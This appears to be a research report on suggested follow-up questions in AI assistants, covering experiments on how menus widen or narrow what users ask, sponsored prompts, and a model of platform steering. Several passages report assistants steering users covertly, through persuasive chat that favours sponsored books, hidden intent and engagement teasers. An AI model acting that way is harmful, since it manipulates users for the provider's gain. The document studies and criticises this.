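Liu and colleagues base suggested questions on what the reply is missing. A model first answers the original question from several perspectives, such as the technical, ethical and practical, and merges the results into a fuller answer. It then compares this answer with the reply the user received, lists what the reply left out, and writes questions about those gaps.

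In their example, someone asks how clouds form and learns that water vapor cools. A fuller answer would add that the vapor condenses around dust particles. The gap leads to the question "What role do particles play in cloud formation?"

For the job offer, a fuller answer might add what the user would give up by leaving, how the move would affect other people and whether it could be reversed. The buttons could then read "What would I give up by leaving?", "What would my partner do there?" and "Could I come back if it doesn't work out?" The first method would probably not produce these questions after a reply about salaries and removal firms, because nothing in that reply leads to them.

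To test the method, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more than 25,000 such questions about discussions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained one copy of a small language model on these and people's own follow-up questions from the forum, and a second copy on people's questions alone. Each copy wrote up to ten questions about each answer, and software grouped the questions by meaning. For every ten questions, the copy trained only on people's questions produced about 6.5 distinct groups, and the copy trained on both produced 8.7. A third copy, trained on only 2,790 of the generated questions, did almost as well as the best, so the improvement didn't depend on having more data.

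These scores describe the suggested questions, and more varied buttons don't guarantee that users will ask more varied questions. Liu and colleagues also accept a question only if the fuller answer contains the answer to it, so a concern that the model overlooks in the first step can't become a button. A designer could reduce this risk by adding perspectives to that step, such as reasons not to go ahead or the interests of other people.

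Always giving the fuller answer would make many replies too long, and buttons let users choose which gaps to fill. But the reply itself should include important information, because many users will never press a button. If the job is abroad and the user needs a visa, for example, the reply should mention it.

### When people can click instead of type

None of the most relevant experiments studied an ordinary conversation, in which people bring their own problem to an assistant and see suggestions under the reply. Some counted questions but assigned the task, and others measured the variety of people's ideas or of the posts they looked at.

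*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) directly compares a chatbot with clickable questions to one without. In August 2023, 300 people in Japan used a GPT-3.5 chatbot to form opinions on three proposals from high school debates, such as letting restaurant customers take leftovers home. The analysis covers 282 of them.

Everyone began with the same pre-filled question asking for an overview of the proposal. One chatbot only answered the question. Another added one-line summaries of what a supporter and an opponent might think. The third added only that some people would be in favor and others against "for a certain reason". The fourth added the same hint with links for requesting those people's opinions, and each opinion came with further links.

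| Chatbot | Questions per proposal | Minutes per proposal | Said they had considered several perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 3.56 | 9.4 | 35% |
| Answer with both opinions | 3.54 | 8.9 | 52% |
| Answer with a hint | 4.27 | 11.3 | 63% |
| Answer with a hint and links | 4.96 | 9.6 | 63% |

People with links asked the most questions but typed the fewest, 2.04 per proposal compared with 3.56 for people with the plain chatbot. If these counts include the opening question, people with links typed only about one question of their own, while people with the plain chatbot typed between two and three. People with links asked between 59% and 72% of their questions by clicking. The range is wide because the averages for clicked and typed questions add up to more than the reported total.

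The extra questions didn't clearly broaden people's opinions. The researchers compared what participants finally wrote with a list of known arguments about each proposal. Participants with links didn't cover a significantly larger share of those arguments than participants with the plain chatbot. This may be because every link was a question about what some person thinks, and only the person varied.

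Hinting without links looked better on this measure. People who saw only the hint covered 47.0% of the known arguments, significantly more than the 42.1% for the plain chatbot. But the reported figure for the chatbot that summarized both opinions was almost the same, at 47.1%, though that result wasn't significant. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that a hint broadens opinions more than a one-line summary does, and people who saw the hint took about two minutes longer per proposal.

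Nearly half of the participants had never used a chatbot to look for information, and most weren't very familiar with the proposals they were writing about. People who know their own problem might click suggested questions less often.

### Suggestions and reflective questions

An assistant can also end its reply by asking the user something, such as "Who else would this move affect?" This is neither a clarifying question, since the assistant has already answered, nor a suggested follow-up, since the user has to supply the content. Sebastian Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared the effects of reflective questions and suggestions on people's ideas. (He is not the Maier of the dispute over nudges.)

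In the first experiment, 486 people thought of new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. Some worked without AI and some had an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1. For others, the model asked reflective questions, offered three suggestions at a time or rewrote the idea itself. The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers, then measured how far the idea was from the average of its group. Larger distances mean more varied ideas:

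| Help from the model | Variety of final ideas | Change from first idea to final idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective questions | 0.379 | +0.07 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.378 | – |
| None | 0.343 | – |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | −0.03 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | −0.09 |

The middle column compares the final ideas with one another, and by that measure the reflective questions produced no more variety than an ordinary chat. The last column is weaker evidence that questions raised variety, suggestions lowered it slightly and rewriting lowered it more, because it measures how far people moved from the group's average first idea. That distance would grow if everyone moved in the same new direction, even if their ideas became no more varied. The questions also came with facts about the car parts and analogies from other fields, so any benefit can't be attributed to the questions alone.

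The order changed in the second experiment, in which 640 people invented a product for British students that would sell for less than £40. Ideas developed with suggestions were about as varied as those from an ordinary chat, while ideas developed with reflective questions were clearly less varied. Sebastian Maier and colleagues suggest that inventing a product makes people think about real needs, so they use suggestions as inspiration instead of adopting them. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

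In both experiments, ideas that the model rewrote in one go were less varied than those developed with reflective questions. Reflective questions also improved human raters' scores for idea quality in both experiments compared with no AI, but suggestions did not.

The researchers read 20 conversations of each kind from the first experiment and found a possible explanation. Of the people who got suggestions, 25% added nothing of their own and 55% added only minor details. Everyone in the sample who got reflective questions developed the idea substantially or added something new. One person had thought of using a car's cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras could see in the dark, the idea grew into a security system.

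Reflective questions take effort, though. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the mental demand at 60 with reflective questions and 50 with an ordinary chat. Suggestions were almost as demanding, at 58, but didn't improve the ideas in this experiment. Participants had to read three suggestions and then write their own version, which is harder than clicking a button, so ordinary suggested follow-ups are probably less demanding.

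### When people don't know what to ask

Clickable options appear to help most when people have no request in mind. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied people who are bored with their social media feed but can't say what they would rather see. Xie and Qi both work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content platform, and built their assistant, RED-REC, around its posts. The participants were 28 daily users of content platforms, recruited mainly through university mailing lists.

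Each participant browsed a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories. For half of the participants, after a while, RED-REC described the feed (for example, as 75% food and fashion) and offered three or four options, such as more travel, less food or a surprise. The other half had the same language model in a chat panel that showed "How can I help you?" and waited for input.

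In 15 minutes, people with the options looked at posts from an average of 7.4 of the 14 categories, compared with 4.1 for people with the chat panel. Entropy, which measures how evenly the posts were spread across categories, rose by 1.24 bits with the options and 0.43 bits with the chat panel. Seven of the 14 people with the chat panel didn't open it in the first five minutes, and four of those seven later said they hadn't known what to say. People with the options felt no less in control than people with the chat panel.

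This difference came only partly from the options. RED-REC also told people what was in their feed and, after they clicked, gradually mixed in new posts, so the system itself added some of the extra variety. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only 14 people. Looking at a post is easier than asking a question, so a similar menu might do less to broaden what people ask.

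RED-REC's options also had a different purpose from most suggested follow-ups. The model based them on what the person had been looking at, much as other models base follow-ups on the last exchange, but its task was to offer ways to move on to something different. A model asked to predict the user's next message would be unlikely to suggest "Surprise me with something completely new."

A larger experiment tested what happens when people can't see what is available. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalog of about 4,000. One in 20 could win a ticket to the event they chose, or money, so it made sense to choose carefully. Some of the 362 people in the analysis used filters with drop-down lists of dates and event types, some had only a chat with an AI model, and some had both:

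| Average per person | Filters | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event types searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalog | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

People with only a chat box searched for what they assumed the catalog contained. One person asked for food-related events, although the catalog had only music, sports, and arts and theater. A drop-down list would have shown those categories at once. The researchers also tried newer models in the chat, but found no significant differences between GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

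People with only a chat box also chose from the top of the list more often than people with only filters, but not significantly more often than people with both. Allu and Kagan suggest that typing and waiting made people tired. A simpler explanation may be the order of the list. The chat sorted events by how well they matched the request, while the filters sorted them by date, so choosing from the top made more sense in the chat.

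How the interface affected the value people placed on their chosen event depended on what they were looking for. About 35% said they had started without a particular event in mind. In this group, people with only a chat valued their choice about $16 less than people with filters, and $21 less than people with both. Among the 18% who said they had wanted a specific event, the interface made no significant difference. However, this group had only about 65 people across three interfaces, which may be too small to reliably detect a moderate difference. People also described their aim only after searching, so the interface may have influenced their answers.

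The filters are only partly like suggested follow-ups. They listed every event type and stayed on the screen, so people could see all their options. Three buttons under a reply show only a small fraction of the possible questions. A user who mistakes these for the whole subject will be misled, as people were when they looked at a diagram of car faults that left out some causes.

### When a menu widens and when it narrows

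The effect of suggested questions depends on what people would ask without them, which can also be narrow. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial subject, such as universal health care, with either a web search or a GPT-4 chat. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents, and neither offered suggestions. Queries that favored a person's existing opinion outnumbered those that went against it by 1.5% of all queries with the web search and by about 15% to 16% with the chat.

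The participants' essays were no more one-sided after the chat, and their opinions didn't shift measurably. But the experiment is early evidence that the questions people ask without a menu of suggestions shouldn't be treated as an ideal. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that expressed the person's own opinion made their questions even more one-sided. Suggestions based on such a conversation would probably lean the same way, although Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

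The results look less contradictory once we consider what people would have done without options to click. In Xie and Qi's experiment, they would often have asked nothing, and many of Allu and Kagan's participants would have searched for a single type of event, so options could only broaden what they asked. In the Japanese study, people with the plain chatbot already typed several questions per proposal, so adding links mostly replaced typing with clicking.

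The same menu of suggested questions can widen the range of subjects one user asks about and narrow another's. In an invented example, two users with job offers see three buttons, covering the salary, living costs and the move. The first user can't think of anything to ask and clicks two buttons, so they ask about two subjects instead of none. The second would have typed questions about the salary, the move, a partner's work and a sick parent. The buttons for the first two are good enough to click, and after reading two long replies, this user closes the app without asking about the partner's work or the parent.

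Comments from people who used the links in the Japanese study show the same contrast. One couldn't think of any new questions and relied on the links. Another had already chosen a side and used the chatbot to find data that supported it.

The evidence that suggested follow-ups widen what users ask is better than the evidence that they narrow it. Xie and Qi's participants, who had no clear aim, saw more with a menu, and Allu and Kagan found that lacking a menu harmed people who had no specific event in mind. No experiment here showed that suggested follow-ups reduced the variety of questions from people with a clear aim. The case for narrowing rests on the drop in typed questions in the Japanese study, the repeated question in the planning task, and the small loss of variety in one of Sebastian Maier's two experiments. Participants in both of Maier's experiments wrote down an idea before seeing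 any suggestions, but in the other experiment, suggestions kept the ideas varied.

People who know exactly what they want are probably less easily steered by suggested questions. Someone who wants tickets for one team will type its name whichever buttons appear. The people most at risk are likely those with several concerns they haven't yet put into words. They could have typed their own question after a moment's thought, but an acceptable button lets them skip that thought.

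Suggested follow-ups that only continue the current subject can lead an undecided user to ask more questions without asking more varied ones. For example, if someone is deciding whether to leave their job for a new one and all three buttons are about accepting the offer, they may ask three questions and learn nothing about staying.

The user's message gives the assistant some idea of which case it is dealing with. A user who asks "What should I think about?" may want a few different directions, including "Should I go at all?" and "What would my partner do there?" A user who asks "What is a fair relocation allowance for a family of four?" has a clear aim and may need only an empty message box after the answer. Users' behavior can also change during a conversation. In Xie and Qi's experiment, 13 of 14 people only clicked in the first round, but four of the nine who went on to a third round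 had started to type. Buttons could therefore be more prominent at the start and less so once users begin writing their own questions.

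## When the provider gains from the user's next question

Most of the steering described so far has been accidental. A model predicts what people are likely to ask, or a form has the middle price already ticked, and perhaps nobody planned the effect. But a provider can have a reason to prefer one next question to another. Suppose a removal firm pays for the "Plan the move" button under the answer about the job offer. The button is still just as useful to someone who has decided to go, but the provider would now lose money by replacing it with "Should I go at all?"

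### What providers stand to gain

Advertising is the clearest case. In 2024 the AI search engine Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives an example for the job site Indeed: "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" Perplexity labeled these questions "sponsored", and the brands did not write or edit the answers, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands*. Paying for the question alone can still benefit the advertiser, because even a neutral answer about using Indeed is about Indeed rather than its competitors.

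Perplexity said it needed ad revenue to share with publishers because subscriptions alone did not bring in enough (Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*). Ryan Foutty, a Perplexity executive, presented the sponsored questions as a service that helps users work out what to ask next. In The Keyword's *Perplexity tests ‘sponsored follow-up question’ ads*, he says 40% of users click on related questions. That figure covers related questions in general, so it doesn't show how many users clicked the sponsored ones.

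Perplexity stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to EMARKETER. By February 2026 it had phased out the ads and had no plans to bring them back (Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*). Its executives said that users need to believe they are getting the best possible answer (PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*). They worried that ads would weaken trust in the answers, even though brands had never been able to edit them. In an Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, which suggests the worry was justified.

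Amazon, by contrast, sells sponsored prompts that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one can open a conversation with its shopping assistant, formerly Rufus and now part of Alexa for Shopping. Amazon Ads told US advertisers in *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) that it would enroll their existing campaigns automatically and charge for clicks from 25 March 2026. A leaked pitch deck includes a prompt about why the shopper should choose a particular brand's shirt, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (2026). That wording invites reasons to buy, whereas a shopper typing freely might have asked whether the shirt shrinks or whether a cheaper one is as good.

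The provider's incentive also depends on how advertisers pay. Perplexity charged by how often it showed an ad, so it earned money whether or not anyone asked the question in it. Amazon earns from a prompt only when a shopper clicks it, so it has a direct reason to word and place prompts to get more clicks.

Amazon also gains from the sales that follow. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) says almost one in five shoppers who use a prompt go on talking to the assistant about the same brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6%. It doesn't explain how either figure was measured. Amazon has also said that customers who use Rufus while shopping are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. This is weak evidence that the assistant causes purchases, because people who are about to buy have more questions to ask.

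Software companies may want users to discover more of a product. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes follow-up suggestions designed partly for this purpose in Adobe's marketing software. The researchers first looked at what users asked next without these suggestions. About 36% of next questions were unrelated to the conversation so far, 30% expanded on the topic and 11% followed up on the reply. The system suggests only expansions and follow-ups, which together made up 41% of these questions.

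Ten annotators compared its suggestions with those of a simpler system. They preferred the new suggestions more often for revealing features (33% of comparisons against 23%) and for usefulness (35% against 28%), and rated most of the remaining pairs equally good. So the company's and the user's interests can coincide, at least in software the user's employer has already paid for. But the study did not measure whether users went on to ask different questions.

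A provider's interest in longer conversations is harder to document. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It does look at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes they will subscribe. A closing offer might bring people back because it helps them, or keep them in the chat by withholding something. The teasers that OpenAI set out to reduce in March 2026 look more like an attempt to withhold something. According to a Particle.news summary, the release notes list "if you want", "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…". Reddit users had complained that such endings were there to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

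The complaints don't prove that OpenAI wanted the teasers. A model could learn to use them in training if people rate such endings highly, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that an earlier update had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

When a subscriber on a flat fee sends another message, the provider pays for the computing and earns nothing extra. But if the assistant shows ads, each message is another chance to earn money from one. EMARKETER reports that OpenAI is introducing sponsored links in ChatGPT.

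### How far questions alone can steer

A provider can profit from a conversation just by choosing the questions, without lying or arguing. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models what a platform can achieve this way. In the model, the platform has a set of items and knows what it earns from each, but at first neither the platform nor the user knows what the items are worth to the user.

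Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user sees the average value of each group, picks the group with the highest average and gives up the rest. The next question divides the chosen group, and so on until the user has picked a single item. "Casual or fine dining?" divides restaurants this way. So does "Do you want this one, or something else?", which Banchio and colleagues call a recommendation. They prove that a platform can get its best guarantee by starting with a recommendation, so it doesn't need more elaborate questions.

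Suppose the user with the job offer needs a removal firm. After trying all three available firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, the user would rate them 6, 1 and 9 out of 10. Alder pays the platform the most. The assistant asks, "Would you like Alder, or another firm?" Alder is worth 6 and the other two average 5, so the user takes Alder. If the assistant had listed all three, the user would have taken Cedar.

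No series of questions could have led this user to Birch. When a set of firms is divided into groups, at least one group has an average at least as high as the whole set's. The user picks the group with the highest average, so the average never falls from one question to the next. The three firms average 5.33, so the user must end up with a firm worth at least that much. If the platform knew the user's tastes, it could lead the user to any such firm with a single recommendation, because that firm would also be worth at least as much as the average of the others.

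This protects users from the worst items, but the standard can be very low. If one of ten firms were rated 9, one were rated 1 and eight were rated 0, the average would be 1. The platform could then sell the firm rated 1, since the other nine also average 1 and ties in the model go to the platform.

The user never regrets a step, for much the same reason. After each choice, the next question includes at least one group as good as anything the user just turned down. The user who took Alder turned down a group averaging 5, which was the correct choice given what they saw, but they never saw Cedar's 9 on its own. A platform can therefore influence the result without giving users any reason to complain, so satisfaction with each step is poor evidence that the questions were neutral.

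Now suppose Alder is worth 1 to the platform, Birch 0.5 and Cedar 0.1. The platform doesn't know the user's tastes, so it looks for a plan that works reasonably well with any user. Banchio and colleagues judge a plan by what the platform earns as a share of the most it could have earned from that user if it had known their tastes. Two users are especially awkward for the platform, because both like Cedar best:

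| User's ratings (Alder, Birch, Cedar) | Most the platform could earn | Assistant recommends Alder first | Assistant recommends Birch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 (Alder) | User takes Alder, platform earns 1 | User ends up with Cedar, platform earns 0.1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.5 (Birch) | User ends up with Cedar, platform earns 0.1 | User takes Birch, platform earns 0.5 |

If the assistant always starts with Alder, the user in the second row turns it down and then picks Cedar over Birch. The platform earns 0.1 when it could have earned 0.5, so this plan guarantees only 0.2 of the achievable payoff. Every other fixed plan is worse. Starting with Birch, starting with Cedar, or listing all three firms earns 0.1 from the user in the first row, who could have brought in 1.

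The platform does better by choosing its first recommendation at random. If it recommends Alder with probability 0.53 and Birch with probability 0.47, it earns an average of about 0.58 from the user in the first row (0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.1), or 58% of the possible 1. From the user in the second row it earns about 0.29 (0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.1), which is 58% of the possible 0.5. Recommending Alder more often would earn more from the first user but less from the second, so 58% is the highest share the platform can guarantee. This share shrinks as the number of items grows, and with ten items it can be as low as about 11%, when nine of them pay equally well and the tenth pays almost nothing.

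Random order can therefore benefit the platform as well as treat options fairly. In this example the assistant never opens with Cedar, so a designer can't assume that a menu is neutral just because its order varies.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues from this result that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this fragility counts against regulatory demands for full transparency. But in the example, the fragility hurts only the platform. When the fixed plan fails, the user in the second row gets their favorite firm.

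### Where real conversations differ from the model

Banchio and colleagues, who did much of the work while at Google, call their paper a theoretical exercise and say they make no claims about whether these policies are practical. Several of its assumptions are unrealistic, and they don't all bias its results in the same direction.

The model's least realistic assumption is that users can see the average value of a group without effort or error. Someone who reads "or another firm?" has to guess what the other firms are like. People who saw the shortened diagram of car faults badly underestimated what it left out. A user who underrates the other firms in the same way might accept one that is worse than average, and the model's one protection for users would then fail.

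The model also assumes that the platform shows every item, at least as part of a group. When Banchio and colleagues drop this assumption, the result depends on what users know and what alternatives they have. If users know nothing about the hidden items and never leave, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable item. Three suggested questions under a reply come close to this case, since they leave out nearly everything else the user could ask. Users can type a different question in the message box, but only if they think of one.

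If users may leave for a better alternative, and the platform doesn't know how good that alternative is, the platform no longer gains by hiding items. It has to show a list some of the time, so that users can see the item that would make them stay. With the three removal firms, the same method gives a plan that lists all of them in about 40% of conversations, and the guarantee drops from 0.58 to about 0.40. Users who can easily switch to another assistant or a search engine limit the steering, even if they don't notice it.

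A real assistant may have far more information about the user than the one in the model. If earlier chats show that someone cares mainly about price, the platform can often predict which profitable firm they would accept, and has less need to randomize. Real users also look further ahead than those in the model, and may become suspicious when every question leads to the same brand. The platform in the model earns money only from the item the user ends up with, so the model doesn't cover a provider that profits from a longer conversation.

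### When the assistant can also argue

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on commercial steering, which tested what happens when the assistant can also argue for a product. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495 and believed they would receive it. Some used a search page, and others chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The program randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so without any promotion, about 20% of choices would have been sponsored books.

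| How the program promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first in a row | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chat that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuading chat, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favored.

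The second row is the most relevant to someone designing a menu. In that version, the chat showed books in a swipeable carousel, put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, about 7 percentage points more than the 20% expected by chance. That difference is larger than the effect of being listed first on most ballots. But the 26.8% was not significantly higher than the 22.4% for the search page, so the chat format itself may have added nothing.

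Persuasion in the text accounts for the rest of the jump to 61.2%. The models nearly always praised sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each, and linked them to what the reader had said they liked. The models were also much more likely to attach caveats to the other books or describe them flatly. These caveats and flat descriptions predicted the reader's choice better than the praise did. However, Salvi and colleagues did not vary the techniques separately, so they can't say how much each contributed.

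A button has no room for 67 extra words, so the 61.2% result is weak evidence of what a plain menu can do. But some menus contain short arguments, such as the clarifying questions in Zheng's experiment, which gave a benefit and a drawback for each answer. A provider with a stake in the user's choice could write a strong benefit for one answer and a worrying drawback for the other, and the results for books suggest that the drawback would be the greater concern.

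The stakes were also low. After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar. People who value a book at less than a dollar have little reason to resist a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues stress that persuaded readers kept their books about as often as the others, and they take this as a sign of real conviction. But once participants learned what the experiment was about, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search page group.

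An older experiment comes closer to clarifying questions. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 asked shoppers about their preferences while steering them toward one of two products. About 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favored it, although the purchase was hypothetical. The paper also includes an invented dialogue in which the assistant asks a customer buying a bag whether they carry a laptop, apparently to find the right size, and then uses the answer to sell a laptop sleeve. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of such questions from the effect of the surrounding sales talk.

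### Suggestions that people ignore

Steering can also work on people who never accept a suggestion. In two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty. Some of them got autocomplete suggestions from an AI model that the researchers had told to favor one side. When one participant typed "In my view", the model completed the sentence with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

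Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who had written without them. This included participants who had not accepted a single suggestion. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*

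Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did. According to the researchers, this is because people who write with biased suggestions partly express the view themselves, which can change what they think. That can't fully explain the effect on people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also influenced the words they typed.

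Of the menus covered so far, the predicted message in Codex is the most similar to the suggestions in the experiments, because it appears where the user is about to type. For other suggested follow-ups, the experiments mainly support the idea that counting clicks can miss some of the steering. They don't show that buttons change opinions by half a point, because the suggestions they tested made one-sided claims about political issues, and the researchers measured what people believed, not what they asked next. A follow-up like "How do I negotiate the salary?" assumes that the user will take the job but doesn't explicitly argue for taking it.

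### What a label leaves out

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is to disclose it. In the book experiment, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book when they saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the disclosure may still have had an effect, since the margin of error runs from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with new participants, which makes the two harder to compare. Even a 12-point drop would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

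Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. The label marked the sponsored book, but not the caveats that made the other books look worse. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The other experiments also suggest that awareness gives limited protection. Werner and colleagues found that steering had a weaker but still significant effect on shoppers who noticed it. Warning people about the bias in the autocomplete suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not stop their opinions from shifting.

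A sponsorship label might work better on a follow-up button than on a paragraph of advice, because the button is separate from the answer and users can skip it as they would an ad above search results. None of these experiments tested this, since Salvi's labels appeared only with an assistant that was also trying to persuade.

Even users who notice that a suggested follow-up is labeled as sponsored, and discount it, can't see which question it replaced. If an assistant shows only three follow-ups, a sponsored "Plan the move" may take the place of "What would my partner do there?" A rule that requires labels only on paid placements also wouldn't cover teasers that keep the chat going or suggestions that promote the provider's own features, since neither has an outside advertiser.

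## Measuring how far a menu steers

Researchers can estimate how a menu changes what a group of users ask by running an experiment that compares their questions with and without it. A single conversation isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the user would have asked without the menu. Providers are best placed to run the experiment because they control the menu and have the real conversations, but outside researchers can run a smaller version with recruited participants.

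### The experiment, step by step

The study's designer first has to define the outcome, which is the theme and wording of the user's next question after the assistant's reply. The list of themes should come from questions that people typed when they saw no menu. If it came from the menu's buttons, any theme the buttons leave out would be counted as "other". The list also needs an entry for users who ask nothing more, because a menu can prompt a question from people who would otherwise have stopped.

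Wording matters because questions on the same theme can rest on different assumptions. "How do I negotiate the salary?" takes for granted that the user will accept the job, while "Is the salary worth moving for?" leaves that decision open. The designer can record whether each question makes this assumption. Simply measuring how similar the questions' wording is would overstate the menu's influence, because everyone who clicks a button sends identical words, including people who were about to ask the same thing in their own way.

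Next, the designer randomly assigns users to no menu, the usual menu, or a menu with different content. Each user should stay in one group for the whole trial, because someone who saw a menu on Monday may remember it on Tuesday. The model and its instructions for writing replies should be the same for everyone.

The third group helps separate the effect of having buttons from the effect of their content. Its menu might offer "What would I give up by leaving?", "Could I get a better offer where I am?" and "Could I come back if it doesn't work out?" If each menu draws users toward its own themes, the content is steering them. If both menus reduce questions about a sick parent, which neither mentions, the presence of buttons alone may displace those questions. Rotating the order of the options in both menus keeps their position from skewing the comparison.

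The assistant can also write the usual menu for the no-menu group and store it without showing it. The designer can then count how many of these users typed a question that the menu would have offered.

The coder who classifies the questions shouldn't know which group they came from. A coder who sees the same sentence 40 times will guess that it came from a button, so each distinct wording should go to the coder only once. A language model can do most of the classifying. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

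People should still check a sample of the classifier's labels, because even random errors hide part of the effect. If a classifier sorts questions into four themes and mislabels 20% of them, with the errors spread evenly over the other three themes, a true difference of 30 percentage points will be measured as 22.

The last step is to compare the groups. In this invented example, everyone asks one further question about the job offer:

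| Theme of the next question | No menu | Usual menu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 25% | 55% | +30 |
| Living costs | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| The move | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Whether to accept | 25% | 5% | −20 |

Displacement is the smallest share of questions that must have changed theme because of the menu. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (30 + 0 + 10 + 20) / 2 = 30%. The sum is halved because each question that changes theme counts twice, once in the theme it leaves and once in the theme it joins. Entropy, which measures how evenly the questions are spread, falls from 2.0 to 1.6 bits.

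The true share could be higher than 30%, because opposite changes cancel out. If the menu led ten people to ask about the move instead of living costs, and ten others to do the opposite, the table would look the same. Displacement also doesn't count changes within a theme.

In a small trial, however, chance alone produces some displacement. If the menu had no effect and four themes were equally common, displacement would still average about 10% with 100 users in each group, and about 2% with 2,000. The designer can check for this by randomly shuffling the users' group labels, recalculating displacement, and repeating this many times. If hardly any shuffles give a displacement as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

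### Why the capture rate misleads

The capture rate is the share of next messages that users pick from the menu instead of typing. Providers can measure it easily by counting clicks and typed messages, but it includes clicks by people who would have asked the same thing anyway.

Suppose 70% of users who see the usual menu click a button, and 36% of users whose menu is generated but hidden type essentially the same question as one of its buttons. If nobody who saw the buttons typed one of those questions, the menu raised the share of users asking them by 34 percentage points, and about half of the clicks only saved some typing.

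*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) found that about 30% of the Amazon product page views in its data came from recommendations. But someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

To find out how many clicks the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped, for example after a book's author appeared on television. They kept only cases where direct visits to the recommended products stayed roughly level, which suggests that interest in those products hadn't also risen. In those cases, the links probably caused any extra clicks on the recommendations.

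About 3% of the extra visitors clicked a recommendation. At that rate, an ordinary week's visitors would have produced only about a quarter of the clicks that Amazon's recommendations actually got, so at least 75% of those clicks would probably have happened anyway.

The products that drew crowds of visitors were unusually popular, and many were e-books, so the figure may not hold for all of Amazon. But it fits the results of a randomized trial on a Latin American shopping site. A quarter of Amazon's 30% is about 8%, and recommendations in the trial raised page views per user by 5–9%.

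This report has no comparable figure for assistants. Suggestions that predict the most likely next question should get many clicks from users who would have asked it anyway, and suggestions about what the reply left out should get fewer such clicks. A menu with a lower capture rate could therefore change more of what users ask. The capture rate also doesn't count steering that happens without a click.

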